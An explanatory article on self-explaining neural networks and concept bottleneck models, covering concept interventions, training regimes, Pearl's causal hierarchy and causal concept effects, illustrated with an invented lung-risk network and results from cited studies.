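# Changing the Intermediate Concepts of Self-Explaining Neural Networks: When the Answers Are Causal Explanations

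## What is a self-explaining network, and what is a "what if" question to it?

A self-explaining neural network first computes values for a few *concepts*, which are properties with human-readable names such as "bone spurs" on an x-ray or "black wings" on a bird, and then computes its answer from those values. The explanation is therefore part of the computation. Most networks for images or text turn raw input, such as the pixels of an x-ray, straight into an answer, and anyone who wants a reason for the answer has to reconstruct one afterwards.

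This order allows "what if" questions. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a radiologist who grades knee arthritis with a network and wants to know whether the network's grade would change if its value for "bone spur" were different. If the network has such a value, she can overwrite it and recompute the grade. With an ordinary network she can only change pixels, and no single pixel represents a bone spur.

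### From input to concepts to output

A concept bottleneck model consists of two functions. A *concept encoder* g turns the input x into concept values g(x), and a *label predictor* f turns those values into the final output, so the whole network computes f(g(x)). *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) uses these names. The model is called a "bottleneck" because f receives only the concept values, so the x-ray can influence the grade only through them.

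The idea is older than its name. Koh and colleagues trace it to 2009 work on recognising faces and identifying animals, which ordinary networks soon overtook in accuracy. Part of their own contribution was a method for adapting an existing network, which resizes one of its layers to have one unit per concept and adds a training penalty that ties each unit to its concept.

Training then requires examples with an input, its concept labels and its final label, but in use the network needs only the input. For the knee x-rays, radiologists had supplied ten graded concepts per image. For birds, Koh and colleagues used 11,788 photographs of 200 species with 112 yes-or-no attributes. Because the attribute labels were noisy, they gave every bird the majority label for its species, so if more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled black-winged. *In Defense of Information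 Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes pipelines that don't need human annotators, but they do need concepts that words can express and a large pretrained model that can recognise them, which specialised fields may lack.

An invented example will help from here on. Suppose a network estimates lung risk from a patient's medical file, chest scan included. Its concept encoder computes three concepts, each 1 for yes and 0 for no: smoker (S), damaged lungs (L) and over sixty (A). Its label predictor is

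risk = sigmoid(−3 + 0.5S + 4L + A),

where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. One patient smokes, has damaged lungs and is not yet sixty, so S = 1, L = 1 and A = 0. The sum in the brackets is −3 + 0.5 + 4 + 0 = 1.5, and the network outputs a risk of 0.82.

### Concepts without labels: the design of 2018

The phrase "self-explaining neural network" first belonged to a different design. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, began with linear regression, in which the output is a sum of features, each multiplied by a fixed coefficient. People can read such a model because every coefficient gives the size and direction of one feature's contribution, and the contributions simply add up. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola loosened the model in two ways: a neural network computes the coefficients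 from the input, and concepts take the place of raw features. The output becomes

f(x) = θ(x)₁h(x)₁ + … + θ(x)ₖh(x)ₖ,

where h(x)ᵢ is the degree to which concept i is present in x, and θ(x)ᵢ is the relevance of that concept for this particular x. (The letter f here stands for the whole network.)

In this design, the network learns its own concepts. The function h is the first half of an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then has to rebuild the input from them. A further penalty keeps only a few concepts active for any one input. To find out what a concept stands for, a user looks at the training examples that give it the highest values. In a test on handwritten digits, the top examples for one concept showed diagonal strokes, mostly from sevens, and a person named the concept "diagonal strokes" after looking at them. This concept pushed strongly towards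 the predicted digit in both cases that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola display.

Koh and colleagues used the knee x-rays to test whether such a network learns the concepts that a profession already uses. They trained a network of the 2018 kind and fitted a linear probe, a simple model that predicts a given concept from the network's internal activity. The probe's average error on the radiologists' concepts was about 0.68, compared with 0.53 to 0.54 for bottleneck models trained on the labels. Probing an ordinary network gave about the same error as probing the self-explaining one.

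The other difference lies in the weights. In the lung example, damaged lungs add 4 to the sum for every patient. In the 2018 design that 4 would itself be the output of a network that takes the whole file as its input. Alter the scan so that the lungs look healthy, and the value of the concept falls, but the weight on it moves too, and so may the weights on smoking and age. A little calculus separates the two effects. When x changes slightly, the sum changes partly because the concepts change (θᵢ times the change in hᵢ) and partly because the weights do (hᵢ times the change in θᵢ). Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added a training penalty,

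‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖,

in which ∇ₓf is the slope of the output with respect to the input and J holds the slopes of the concepts. Subtracting leaves the part that comes from moving weights, and the penalty pushes it towards zero. Near any given input the network then behaves much like a linear model with constant weights. The price on handwritten digits was low: accuracy went from 99.11% without the penalty to 98.7% at its strongest setting.

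The penalty keeps the weights steady only between close neighbours. A "what if" question that takes a concept from present to absent makes a large change, so the weights may change too. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola do remove concepts, by setting a concept's weight to zero, to check whether the relevances match the resulting drop in the predicted probability. But all the other weights stay at the values the network computed from an input in which the concept was present. This is a fair test of the sum for that input, but it does not show what the network would output for a similar input without the concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues left the 2018 design out of their comparison of interventions, saying that it offers no clear mechanism for them.

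A concept bottleneck model avoids this difficulty because f is the same function for every input, so any weights that can be read from it are also the same. For the birds, Koh and colleagues used a single linear layer for f, with one weight for each pair of concept and species. For the knees, they used a small three-layer network, in which the effect of one concept could depend on the values of the others.

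### Three ways to train the two parts

Koh and colleagues compared three training regimes, which differ in what the label predictor learns from. In *independent* training, f learns from the true concept labels and g learns separately to predict those labels from the input; the two parts meet only when the network is in use. In *sequential* training, g learns first, and f then learns from the values that the finished g produces, errors included. In *joint* training both learn at once and minimise a weighted sum,

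error on the final label + λ × error on the concepts.

In the lung example, an independent f would learn how risk depends on whether patients really smoked. A sequential f would learn how risk depends on the encoder's estimate of whether they smoked, and could give less weight to a concept that the encoder often gets wrong. Under joint training, the estimate can also shift if a slightly different notion of "smoker" predicts risk better. The number λ limits this shift. As λ approaches zero, the concepts stop mattering and the result is an ordinary network; as it grows without limit, the result approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues chose λ = 1 for the knees and only 0.01 for the birds, the values with the best task accuracy among those that kept concept accuracy high.

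The errors below are on data not used to train the networks. For the knee grades, which run from 0 to 3, the error is a root mean square. For the birds, it is the share of photographs assigned to the wrong species.

| Training regime | What f learns from | Error, knee grade | Error, bird species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | true concept labels | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | output of the finished encoder | 0.418 | 24.3% |
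| Joint | output of an encoder still in training | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Predicting through concepts did not reduce accuracy on the knee task, where sequential and joint training did slightly better than the ordinary network. The arthritis grade is a favourable case, since radiologists use the same concepts when they assign it. Accuracy did fall on the bird task, but joint training recovered more than half of the drop, which Koh and colleagues attribute to the freedom to modify the concepts. The jointly trained encoder also made slightly fewer errors on the concepts themselves, getting 3.1% of the bird attributes wrong, against 3.4% under the other two regimes.

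### One number per concept, or many

In the lung example, each concept is a single number, or *scalar*. An encoder may output a scalar as either 0 or 1, a probability between them, or a *logit*, the unbounded number that a sigmoid turns into a probability. Koh and colleagues connected f to logits in their jointly trained bird classifier because its error was 19.9% with logits and 22.4% with probabilities. They suspected that applying the sigmoid made training harder.

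A single number holds little, and that becomes a problem when the list of concepts leaves out something that matters for the label. If lung risk also depended on asbestos, a network with only S, L and A would have no proper place to record it. One remedy is to add unlabelled units beside the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that this harms interventions, since information then flows around the named concepts, and they proposed to make each concept a *vector*, a list of numbers, instead. Their concept embedding model computes two vectors for every concept, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent", both from the input at hand, along with a probability p that the concept is present. The label predictor receives the blend

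p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻.

If p is 0.1, the blend is 90% "absent" and 10% "present". A user who knows that the concept is present can set p to 1, and f then receives only c⁺.

Espinosa Zarlenga's 2026 paper covers both versions with one definition. The encoder outputs m numbers for each of k concepts, and a *scoring function* turns each group of m numbers into a probability for that concept. The scalar model is the case m = 1. With vectors, though, the representation of "smoker = yes" differs between patients because c⁺ does. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that even with scalars, training only requires each unit to predict its concept and does not prevent it from carrying other information.

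### Seeing, setting and looking back

"What if" has more than one meaning, and the usual tool for keeping the meanings apart is the *structural causal model*, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. It is a set of equations, one per variable, each of which produces a variable's value from its direct causes and from unobserved factors. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, write each equation as

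vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ),

where paᵢ stands for the direct causes of vᵢ (its "parents") and uᵢ for the unobserved factors; a probability distribution over the unobserved factors completes the model. The arrow runs one way. If an equation produces lung damage from smoking, a change in smoking alters the lungs, and a change in the lungs leaves smoking as it was.

The *do-operator* expresses an intervention, written do(X = x), which replaces the equation for X with the constant x and keeps every other equation. This differs from selecting the cases in which X happened to equal x, because in those cases X's usual causes still determine its value.

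Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels. *Observational* questions concern what one variable indicates about another when no one intervenes, such as how high the average risk output is among patients with S = 1. *Interventional* questions concern what happens in general if someone sets a variable. Pearl's example is "What if we ban cigarettes?", and an example for the lung network is what the average output over all patients would be if a user set S to 0 for each of them. *Counterfactual* questions concern what would have been different in a particular case, given what actually happened in it. Pearl's example is a person wondering what would be different had he not smoked for the past two years. For the network, an example is what output this patient, with her damaged lungs and her output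 of 0.82, would have received had she not smoked. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes the last two levels by time, with interventional questions typically concerning the future and counterfactual ones concerning events that have already occurred.

The three can have very different answers, as Bareinboim and colleagues show with an invented drug. A quarter of the population is naturally resistant to a disease. Most resistant people also have high blood pressure, and doctors usually prescribe the drug to people who have it. The drug saves everyone who is resistant and kills everyone who is not. Among people who took it, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who did not. The drug looks good to an observer because doctors gave it mostly to people who would probably have lived anyway. If a health official gives it to everybody, only the resistant 25%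 survive. If she withholds it from everybody, 40% survive.

About 2% of the people who went without the drug and died would have lived if they had taken it. This is lower than the 25% survival rate when everyone takes the drug, because only resistant people survive on it, and someone who died without it was very probably not resistant. To answer the counterfactual question, we use what happened to these people as evidence about their unobserved factors, whereas for the interventional question we average over the whole population. No experiment could have produced the 2%, because these people had already died without the drug.

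Bareinboim and colleagues also prove that data from one level almost always leave the answers at higher levels undetermined. For example, a hospital cannot determine the effects of a smoking ban from patient files alone, however many it collects. The full set of equations makes such answers possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, a causal model predicts the effects of interventions on a system and entails the truth value or the probability of counterfactual claims about it.

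A trained network is a set of equations, and its owner has all of them. For the lung classifier they are

S ← g_S(x), L ← g_L(x), A ← g_A(x), risk ← sigmoid(−3 + 0.5S + 4L + A),

with the patient's file x supplied from outside. Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Concept Graph Models*, apply Pearl's three kinds of question to networks in this way, to the network's own inference and not to the biology of its patients. They also point to something missing from equations of this form. A standard concept bottleneck model treats its concepts as causally independent of one another, and each as a direct cause of the output. Here S, L and A all depend on the file, and none of them appears in the equation of another.

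Suppose the doctor sees the 0.82 and asks what it would have been if the patient had not smoked. S clearly becomes 0. But L is 1 because her lungs are damaged, and smoking may have caused that damage.

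## How is a concept set to a new value, and what does the response show?

The doctor can answer her question most simply by leaving the lungs as they are. She overwrites S with 0, keeps L = 1 and A = 0, and runs the label predictor again. The sum falls from 1.5 to −3 + 0 + 4 + 0 = 1, and the risk falls from 0.82 to 0.73. This is a *concept intervention*, which Koh and colleagues define as replacing one or more of the computed concept values and having f compute a new output from the edited list. The encoder does not run again, and the other concepts keep their values even if they depend on the changed one in real patients.

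### Replacing a digit, a logit or a vector

To change a concept, the user overwrites the encoder's output, replacing a 1 with a 0 if the encoder outputs hard values, or a probability such as 0.9 with 0 or 1. Some properties need more than one replacement. A bird classifier may have separate yes-or-no concepts for "medium-sized" and "large", so testing how it would classify a larger bird requires switching "medium-sized" off and "large" on. In an example from Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, this changes the classification of a black bird with a black beak from crow to raven.

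Logits are harder to set, because no finite logit gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Koh and colleagues therefore take the logits that the encoder produces for a concept on the training data, and use the 5th percentile for "absent" and the 95th for "present". Suppose that 5% of the logits for "smoker" lie below −4 and 5% lie above 3. The user then sets the logit to −4 (a probability of 0.02) to mark a patient as a non-smoker, or to 3 (a probability of 0.95) to mark her as a smoker.

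Koh and colleagues call this rule ad hoc, and it looks weakest for rare concepts. They kept every bird attribute that occurs in at least 10 of the 200 species, or 5%. For an attribute at that threshold, the 95th percentile falls near the border between birds that have it and birds that lack it, so the value used for "present" may be doubtful.

In a concept embedding model, a concept is set to a new value by overwriting its probability p. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues prepare the network for this with a training step called RandInt, which randomly replaces p with the concept's true label, a quarter of the time in their experiments. When this happens, the error on the final label adjusts only the vector that matches the true label. Networks trained with RandInt reacted more strongly to corrections than the same networks trained without it.

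The vectors still depend on the input, which may be a problem when the input is poor. *V-CEM* (2025) describes an experiment with noisy inputs in which corrections helped embedding models less than they helped a variant whose vectors for the same concept value lie closer together.

### Correcting the network's mistakes

Koh and colleagues tested interventions as a way of correcting errors. They measured the error on the final label as they set more and more concepts to their true values. These values came from an *oracle*, a lookup of the dataset's own labels, rather than from a radiologist or birdwatcher.

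For the knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues used validation data to measure how much the predicted grade improved when they corrected each of the ten concepts alone. They ranked the concepts by this improvement and corrected them in the same order for every x-ray. Correcting the first two reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. The concept labels came mostly from a single radiologist, while two radiologists had read each grade and a third had settled certain disagreements. Koh and colleagues take this as a hint that a radiologist and the network together could do better than either alone, but say that proving it would take careful studies with people.

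The bird experiment grouped related attributes, because a person who sees a wing can give all its colour attributes at once. The oracle filled in whole groups in random order, and accuracy improved substantially, but only after it had filled in several groups.

How much correcting the concepts helped depended on how the model was trained. On the knee task, the independent model had the lowest error once the oracle had replaced all ten concepts, although it was slightly worse than the others with no replacements. Its label predictor had been trained on true concept values, which are what an intervention supplies. The joint bird model did not benefit from correction when its label predictor received logits. Using probabilities instead restored the benefit but raised the error before any correction. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint knee model with very little weight on the concept labels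 (λ = 0.01), substituting true values slightly increased its error. They also found that corrections helped less when the label predictor was a single linear layer, even though accuracy before the corrections was similar, and they could not explain why.

Later work showed how much these curves depend on the data. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) corrected every concept in the bird data and reached an error of 0%. When they did the same for photographs of skin diseases, using concepts that dermatologists had chosen, the error stayed around 29%. The bird data are unusually favourable because every bird is labelled with its species' majority attributes, and a complete list of those nearly identifies the species.

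Because of the same labels, a "correction" can set a concept to a value that is false for the photograph. Most of the photographed black terns have black underparts, but some have white ones. Shin and colleagues found that correcting the underparts color of a white-bellied tern helped only if the value was changed to black. A user who enters the color shown in the photograph may therefore get the wrong species.

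Shin and colleagues also found that interventions can increase error when body parts are hidden. A common practice, which Koh and colleagues describe, is to set any attribute not visible in the photograph to 0. If the wing is hidden, a 0 for "black wing" means that the wing is some other colour, even though the photograph doesn't show it. Shin and colleagues tried this on images for which the encoder had already predicted every concept correctly. Interventions should have had no effect, but the error rose to more than seven times its starting value.

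Human users have not reproduced the oracle's gains so far. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) ran two studies using bottleneck models with a slider for each concept. In the first, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs with the sliders available. In the second, 104 lay people played blackjack, and some of them had the sliders. Access to concepts brought people's choices closer to the model's, but their accuracy did not rise significantly. Showing the concepts without sliders had a similar effect on accuracy.

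Seven of the 12 dermatologists moved the sliders, making 93 changes in all. Furby and colleagues classify 48 of these as corrections and 45 as adjustments, in which the person changed a concept repeatedly or chose a value in the middle of the range. Adjustments can come from doubt about the concept or from curiosity about what the model would do. Fourteen of the 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis.

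### Which concept to correct first

An expert who checks concepts one by one would want to start with those whose correction reduces the error most. Shin and colleagues used the bird data to compare several ways of choosing the order. Halving the error took 43 corrections in random order, but 12 when they started with the concepts whose probability was closest to 0.5, where the encoder is least certain. The advantage is smaller if the expert corrects whole groups of attributes. Halving the error then takes 11 of the 28 groups in random order and 7 with the most uncertain first.

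Which concept to check first depends on how much the answer would change the output, as well as on how uncertain the concept is. In the lung network, suppose the encoder outputs probabilities of 0.5 for "smoker" and 0.9 for "damaged lungs" for a second patient, not yet sixty. The sum is −3 + 0.25 + 3.6 = 0.85, and the risk is 0.70. Smoking is the most uncertain concept, but learning the truth about it would move the risk by only about 0.05 either way. Learning that the lungs are damaged would raise the risk to 0.78, while learning that they are healthy, which has a probability of 0.1, would lower it to 0.06. The average size of these two changes, weighted by probability, is 0.13, so the doctor should check the lungs first.

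Shin and colleagues turn this reasoning into a selection rule that computes the expected change in the label probabilities for each concept. The rule did best on the skin photographs, although it beat the random order by less than the best rules did on the birds. For k concepts, it needs 2k + 2 runs of the label predictor, which take little time compared with an expert's work. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies a similar rule to cases that a network has left to a person because its probability doesn't clearly favor one answer. It also accounts for the cost of verifying each concept, and checking stops once the probability is clear enough or no remaining concept would change it.

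The design of the label predictor can reduce the number of concepts a user has to check. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes models in which the designer specifies which concepts each label depends on. In its clothing example, the class "T-shirt" depends directly on a single concept, so a user who doubts that output knows which concept to check.

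### Making an ordinary network respond

Koh and colleagues saw a difficulty with interventions on networks that have no bottleneck. A probe may be able to read a concept from the network's activations, the numbers that its inner layers compute, but it remains unclear how to edit those numbers so that only this concept changes. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose a method in three steps. They train a probe on a small set of examples with concept labels. For a given input with activations z, they then search for new activations z′ that minimise

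λ × (error of the probe's reading of z′ against the desired concepts) + distance between z and z′.

The first term pulls z′ towards the concept values the user wants, and the second keeps z′ close to the original. Finally, the rest of the network computes its output from z′.

To compare such networks with bottleneck models, Laguna and colleagues define *intervenability* as the average over many cases of

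error on the label before the intervention − error after it.

The definition doesn't specify which concepts to replace or what values to use. If randomly chosen concepts are replaced with their true values, the quantity it defines is the gain shown in the curves of Koh and colleagues.

A computer can calculate how this quantity changes with the network's weights, so the quantity can also serve as a training goal. Laguna and colleagues continued to train the later layers on edited activations so that the output after an edit would match the true label. They tested this on chest x-rays, where the network predicted whether there was any finding at all and the concepts were 13 other labels from the radiologists' reports. Giving the ordinary network the true concept values did not improve its predictions. After the extra training, it did, and by more than it improved those of a concept bottleneck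 model. The training also slightly improved the network's predictions without any intervention, raising its AUROC (where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) from 0.789 to 0.808.

These results are useful to a hospital that already has a network and doesn't want to build a new one, but they reveal less about how the old network worked. Laguna and colleagues suspect that its predictions may not have relied strongly on these concepts, and the extra training rewarded exactly the response that intervenability measures. Changing a concept in the tuned network shows how that network uses the concept, not how the original network did.

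### Why a rising accuracy curve is not enough

So far, "response" has meant two measurements. An accuracy curve compares outputs with the right answers, averaged over many cases, as true concept values are supplied. A single-change response compares the same network's outputs before and after one concept is changed, with all other concepts held fixed and without using the right answer. For the first lung patient, removing smoking lowers the predicted risk by 0.09, removing the lung damage lowers it by 0.74, and making her older than sixty raises it by 0.11.

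An accuracy curve can rise steadily even if only one concept is responsible. Suppose the lung network classifies 100 patients as high risk if its output is above 0.5 and low risk otherwise, and that its classification is correct whenever all three concepts are correct. The sum is at most −3 + 0.5 + 0 + 1 = −1.5 with healthy lungs, which means low risk, and at least 1 with damaged lungs, which means high risk, so the classification depends only on L. If the encoder gets L wrong for 12 patients, accuracy starts at 88%.

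Now an oracle corrects one randomly chosen concept per patient. On average this concept is L for 4 of the 12, and accuracy rises to 92%. With two corrections per patient it reaches 96%, and with three, 100%. Correcting smoking (S) or age (A) never changes a verdict, yet the equal steps make it look as though every concept contributed. A network that gave smoking and age a weight of zero would produce the same curve. Changing a single concept distinguishes the two networks, since removing smoking lowers the risk by 0.09 in the first and not at all in the second.

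Espinosa Zarlenga presents a rising curve as an operational test of whether a model uses concepts correctly. This is a reasonable test of the list as a whole, because accuracy could not rise if f ignored every concept, but it does not show which concepts f uses. A flat curve is also ambiguous, because correcting a concept that the encoder already gets right every time changes nothing, however much f relies on it.

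Finding that a network has encoded a property does not show that its predictions depend on that property. *Measuring What Matters* tests a concept embedding model on pictures of robots, some with types of feet that were absent from its training data. The shape of these feet could be recovered from the model's concept vectors, but its label predictor made little use of it.

"What if" questions also differ from corrections because they can involve deliberately false values, as when a doctor removes smoking from a smoker's record. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues came closer to this use by testing deliberately wrong values on images of birds and faces. A few wrong values reduced accuracy only slightly in concept embedding models, but much more in scalar models. Hybrid models, which have unlabelled units beside the concepts, hardly responded to either correct or wrong values.

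Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues consider it an advantage that embedding models tolerate wrong concept values, since experts make mistakes. They suggest that even the vector for the wrong value carries information about the label. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) instead treats a large drop in performance under wrong values as evidence that the output depends on the concepts. On the bird data, its bottleneck model gained more from true values than a concept embedding model did, and lost more when every value was wrong. Tolerance helps when an expert makes a mistake, but it is a drawback for someone asking a "what if" question. She sets a concept to a false value to see its effect, and a tolerant model's output hardly changes.

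### From a desired output back to the concepts

A user can also ask what would have to change for the network to give a different output. The usual answer is a *counterfactual explanation*, a smallest change of concepts that would produce that output. Despite its name, it does not require a causal model. In Pearl's counterfactual questions, by contrast, the user chooses the change and asks for the result.

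The lung patient's risk is 0.82. Suppose the desired output is anything below 0.5. Removing smoking only lowers the risk to 0.73, but removing the lung damage lowers it to 0.08, so that is the smallest change that works. There are only seven other combinations to try with three concepts, but more than 10³⁵ with 118.

*Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Dominici, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) avoids the search by training a generator as part of the network. The encoder turns the image into z, a list of numbers. A concept predictor computes the concepts from z, and f computes the label from the concepts. The generator then takes z, the concepts, the label and the label the user would like instead, and produces a second list, z′. The same concept predictor computes a new set of concepts from z′, and f computes their label. Because the network draws z′ from a probability distribution,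 it can produce several alternatives for the same request.

During training, the desired label is random for each example. The training goal rewards predicting the correct concepts and labels for the original image and the desired label for the new concepts. It also penalizes differences between the distributions of z and z′, so that few concepts change. Dominici and colleagues give the example of a knee with a narrow joint space and bone spurs, which the network assigns grade 2. Removing the bone spurs leaves the grade at 2. When the user asks for grade 1, the generator keeps the bone spurs and removes the narrow joint space.

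Dominici and colleagues compared their network with four existing methods, which they applied to the concepts of a standard bottleneck model. On average over three datasets, 98.5% of their network's proposals produced the requested label, compared with 86.9% to 94.3% for the others. With 7 concepts, the two methods that search step by step needed more than a minute per explanation, while the generator took less than a second. With 118 concepts, those methods needed up to a few hours, and the generator took a few seconds. The generator's proposals generally made close to the fewest changes possible, but unlike an exact search, it cannot guarantee the fewest.

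The generator also changes the network it explains when the two are trained together. Dominici and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures of simple shapes in which shape defined the label but colour was strongly correlated with it. They then measured the average effect of changing each concept on the prediction, for a standard bottleneck model and for a network trained together with its generator. The table gives means over five runs, with standard errors.

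| Altered concept | Standard bottleneck model | Trained jointly with the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Shape 1 | 0.16 ± 0.03 | 0.30 ± 0.15 |
| Shape 2 | 0.13 ± 0.03 | 0.18 ± 0.08 |
| Shape 3 | 0.16 ± 0.03 | 0.32 ± 0.09 |
| Two objects | 0.04 ± 0.01 | 0.16 ± 0.07 |
| Colour | 0.17 ± 0.03 | 0.02 ± 0.01 |

In the standard model, colour had as much effect as any shape. Joint training almost removed colour's effect and increased the others, though the wide errors make the increases for the first two shapes uncertain. Dominici and colleagues attribute the shift to the demand for small changes, which pushes f to rely on the few concepts that decide the label.

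They say this makes the network more responsive to interventions, but responsiveness increased for only some concepts. On the bird data, the average effect of the most influential tenth of concepts rose from 0.0093 to 0.0131, while the average effect of the less influential half fell from 0.0016 to 0.0013. A user who changes one of a bird's many minor attributes will therefore see an even smaller response than before.

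## Is the answer about the model or about the world?

When the doctor overwrote "smoker" and the risk fell from 0.82 to 0.73, she learned how the label predictor responds to one of its inputs. The drop doesn't show that the network would have given the same woman 0.73 if she had never smoked, or that the woman's real risk would have been lower. These are three separate claims, and any of them can be true while the others are false.

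### One patient, three answers

A claim about the *label predictor* can be checked using only the weights. The 0.73 is calculated from them, so no fact about tobacco could make it wrong.

A claim about the *whole model* concerns the output the network would have produced if the patient had been different and the encoder had computed its concepts from her changed file. Suppose the encoder has learned to output S = 1 for every scan that shows damage, because most patients with damaged lungs in its training data smoked. If the woman had never smoked but had the same scan, the encoder would still output 1 for both concepts, and the risk would stay at 0.82. If not smoking had also kept her lungs healthy, the encoder would output 0 for both, and the risk would be 0.05; both risks differ from the one obtained by overwriting the concept.

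A claim about the *world* is about her health, and we can't tell from the weights alone whether it is true. Smoking might have a weight of 0.5 partly because smokers in the training data more often worked with asbestos. The weight would then be too high an estimate of the effect of smoking on someone who was never exposed to asbestos.

A model can reverse cause and effect and still let users correctly answer questions about its reasoning. In their work on Causal Concept Graph Models, whose concepts can depend on one another, Dominici and colleagues describe a model that infers smoking from lung cancer and then predicts a heart attack from smoking. In reality, smoking causes the cancer. If a user sets "lung cancer" to absent, the model's value for smoking can change, and so can its prediction of a heart attack. This correctly describes the model, although removing a tumour does not change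 whether the patient smoked. The model is *causally transparent* as Dominici and colleagues define the term, because users can answer interventional and counterfactual questions about its reasoning.

The claim a user needs depends on what she will do with the answer. An auditor who suspects that a network relies on gender to recognise doctors in photographs needs a claim about the model, while a physician deciding whether to advise a patient to stop smoking needs one about the world.

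### What makes an explanation causal

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarises the philosopher James Woodward's *interventionist account* as the view that causal claims are claims about what happens under interventions. On this account, "Her smoking raised the output" is a causal explanation if intervening to change her smoking would have changed the output, and a strong correlation between the two is not enough.

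All three claims about the lung patient can be causal in this sense. They differ in the target of the intervention (a unit of the network or the patient whose file the network receives) and in the outcome (the network's output or the patient's health). A causal explanation therefore has to specify what changes, what stays fixed and which outcome it explains.

*Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations* (2018) applied Woodward's idea to networks before concept bottleneck models had their name. Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg point out that a user can already set any neuron and observe the effect, but an answer such as "this neuron caused the network to detect a pedestrian" means little to a person. In a bottleneck model the units have names, but a user who intervenes is still setting units.

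### Changing what the picture shows

To test a claim about the whole model, someone has to change the thing in the picture and run the entire network again. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, turned this into a measure. They treat an image I as the product of concepts, such as "car" or "night time", together with unobserved factors. The causal concept effect of a yes-or-no concept C on a classifier f is

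CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)],

where E is an average over images and f stands for the whole classifier, from pixels to output. The intervention comes before the image exists, so any encoder inside f has to process the altered image.

The motivating example is a set of street photographs in which cars and bicycles usually appear together. A classifier may recognise bicycles without using the cars at all. In that case, editing out the cars doesn't change its output for "bicycle", so the causal concept effect of "car" is zero. A method that relies on correlation may still identify cars as a reason for the output.

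Goyal and colleagues tested this with a classifier that sorted pictures of a single bar into horizontal and vertical. The bars were red or green, and the experimenters could recolour a bar without changing its position or width. In one dataset, 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones were red. Recolouring the bars had no effect on the classifier's output, but its average output for "horizontal" was 0.21 higher on red pictures than on green ones. Any accurate classifier would show a gap of about this size because, if the classes are equally large, 60% of the red pictures are horizontal, compared with 40% of the green ones.

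A second test used photographs of bathrooms and showers, some with a cut-out object pasted in. The table compares three scores with the true effect, which is known because the experimenters controlled the images. "Observed difference" is the difference in average output between images with and without the concept. TCAV, an established method, finds a direction in a network's inner activity associated with a concept and reports the share of images for which a small step in that direction raises the class score.

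| Concept, and how often it appears in each class | True effect | Estimate from generated images | Observed difference | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar: 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Red bar: 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pasted object: 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Pasted object: 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

TCAV counts images and does not measure the size of a change, so its column is not on the same scale as the others. The observed difference is on that scale, and it is too high in every row. The classifiers used the misleading concept when it almost always appeared with one class, but a correlation in the data did not by itself determine whether they used it. In another set of bars, 90% of the horizontal and 10% of the vertical ones were red, and the classifier ignored colour when it had enough training data. For the photographs,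 Goyal and colleagues picked two kinds of room that are hard to tell apart, because classifiers learned to ignore the object when the classes were easy to distinguish.

Ordinary photographs have no setting that adds a bicycle, so Goyal and colleagues trained a generator that draws images for a given class and concept value. It draws each image twice from the same random numbers, once with the concept and once without, and the average change in the classifier's output is the estimate in the table. Effects are harder to estimate for a particular image. When the generator started from existing pictures of bars, the estimated effect of colour in the second dataset was 0.30, about half the true value.

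The generator may also learn the correlation it is supposed to remove, for instance by drawing a car whenever someone asks for a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues assume that hidden common causes have little influence, and say that no statistical test can confirm this. They suggest two checks. Changing the class should have a large effect, and changing a random marker unrelated to the class should have almost none. On coloured digits, the first effect was 0.152, out of a maximum of about 0.2, and the second was 0.003. An estimate that passes both checks could still be wrong, though failing either is strong evidence against it.

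### Edited restaurant reviews

People can make such changes to text by hand. Eldar David Abraham and colleagues built *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark based on 2,299 restaurant reviews. Annotators rewrote each review to fit an instruction, such as changing the opinion of the food from negative to positive, and tried to leave everything else unchanged. The edits brought the total to 15,089 texts. Five crowdworkers rated each text from one to five stars and labelled its view of the food, service, noise and ambiance as positive, negative or unknown.

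A classifier that predicts stars can then process both versions of a review. The difference between its two lists of five scores is its response to the edit. An explanation method receives only the original review and a description of the edit, and has to predict that difference. Its error is the distance between the predicted difference and the real one.

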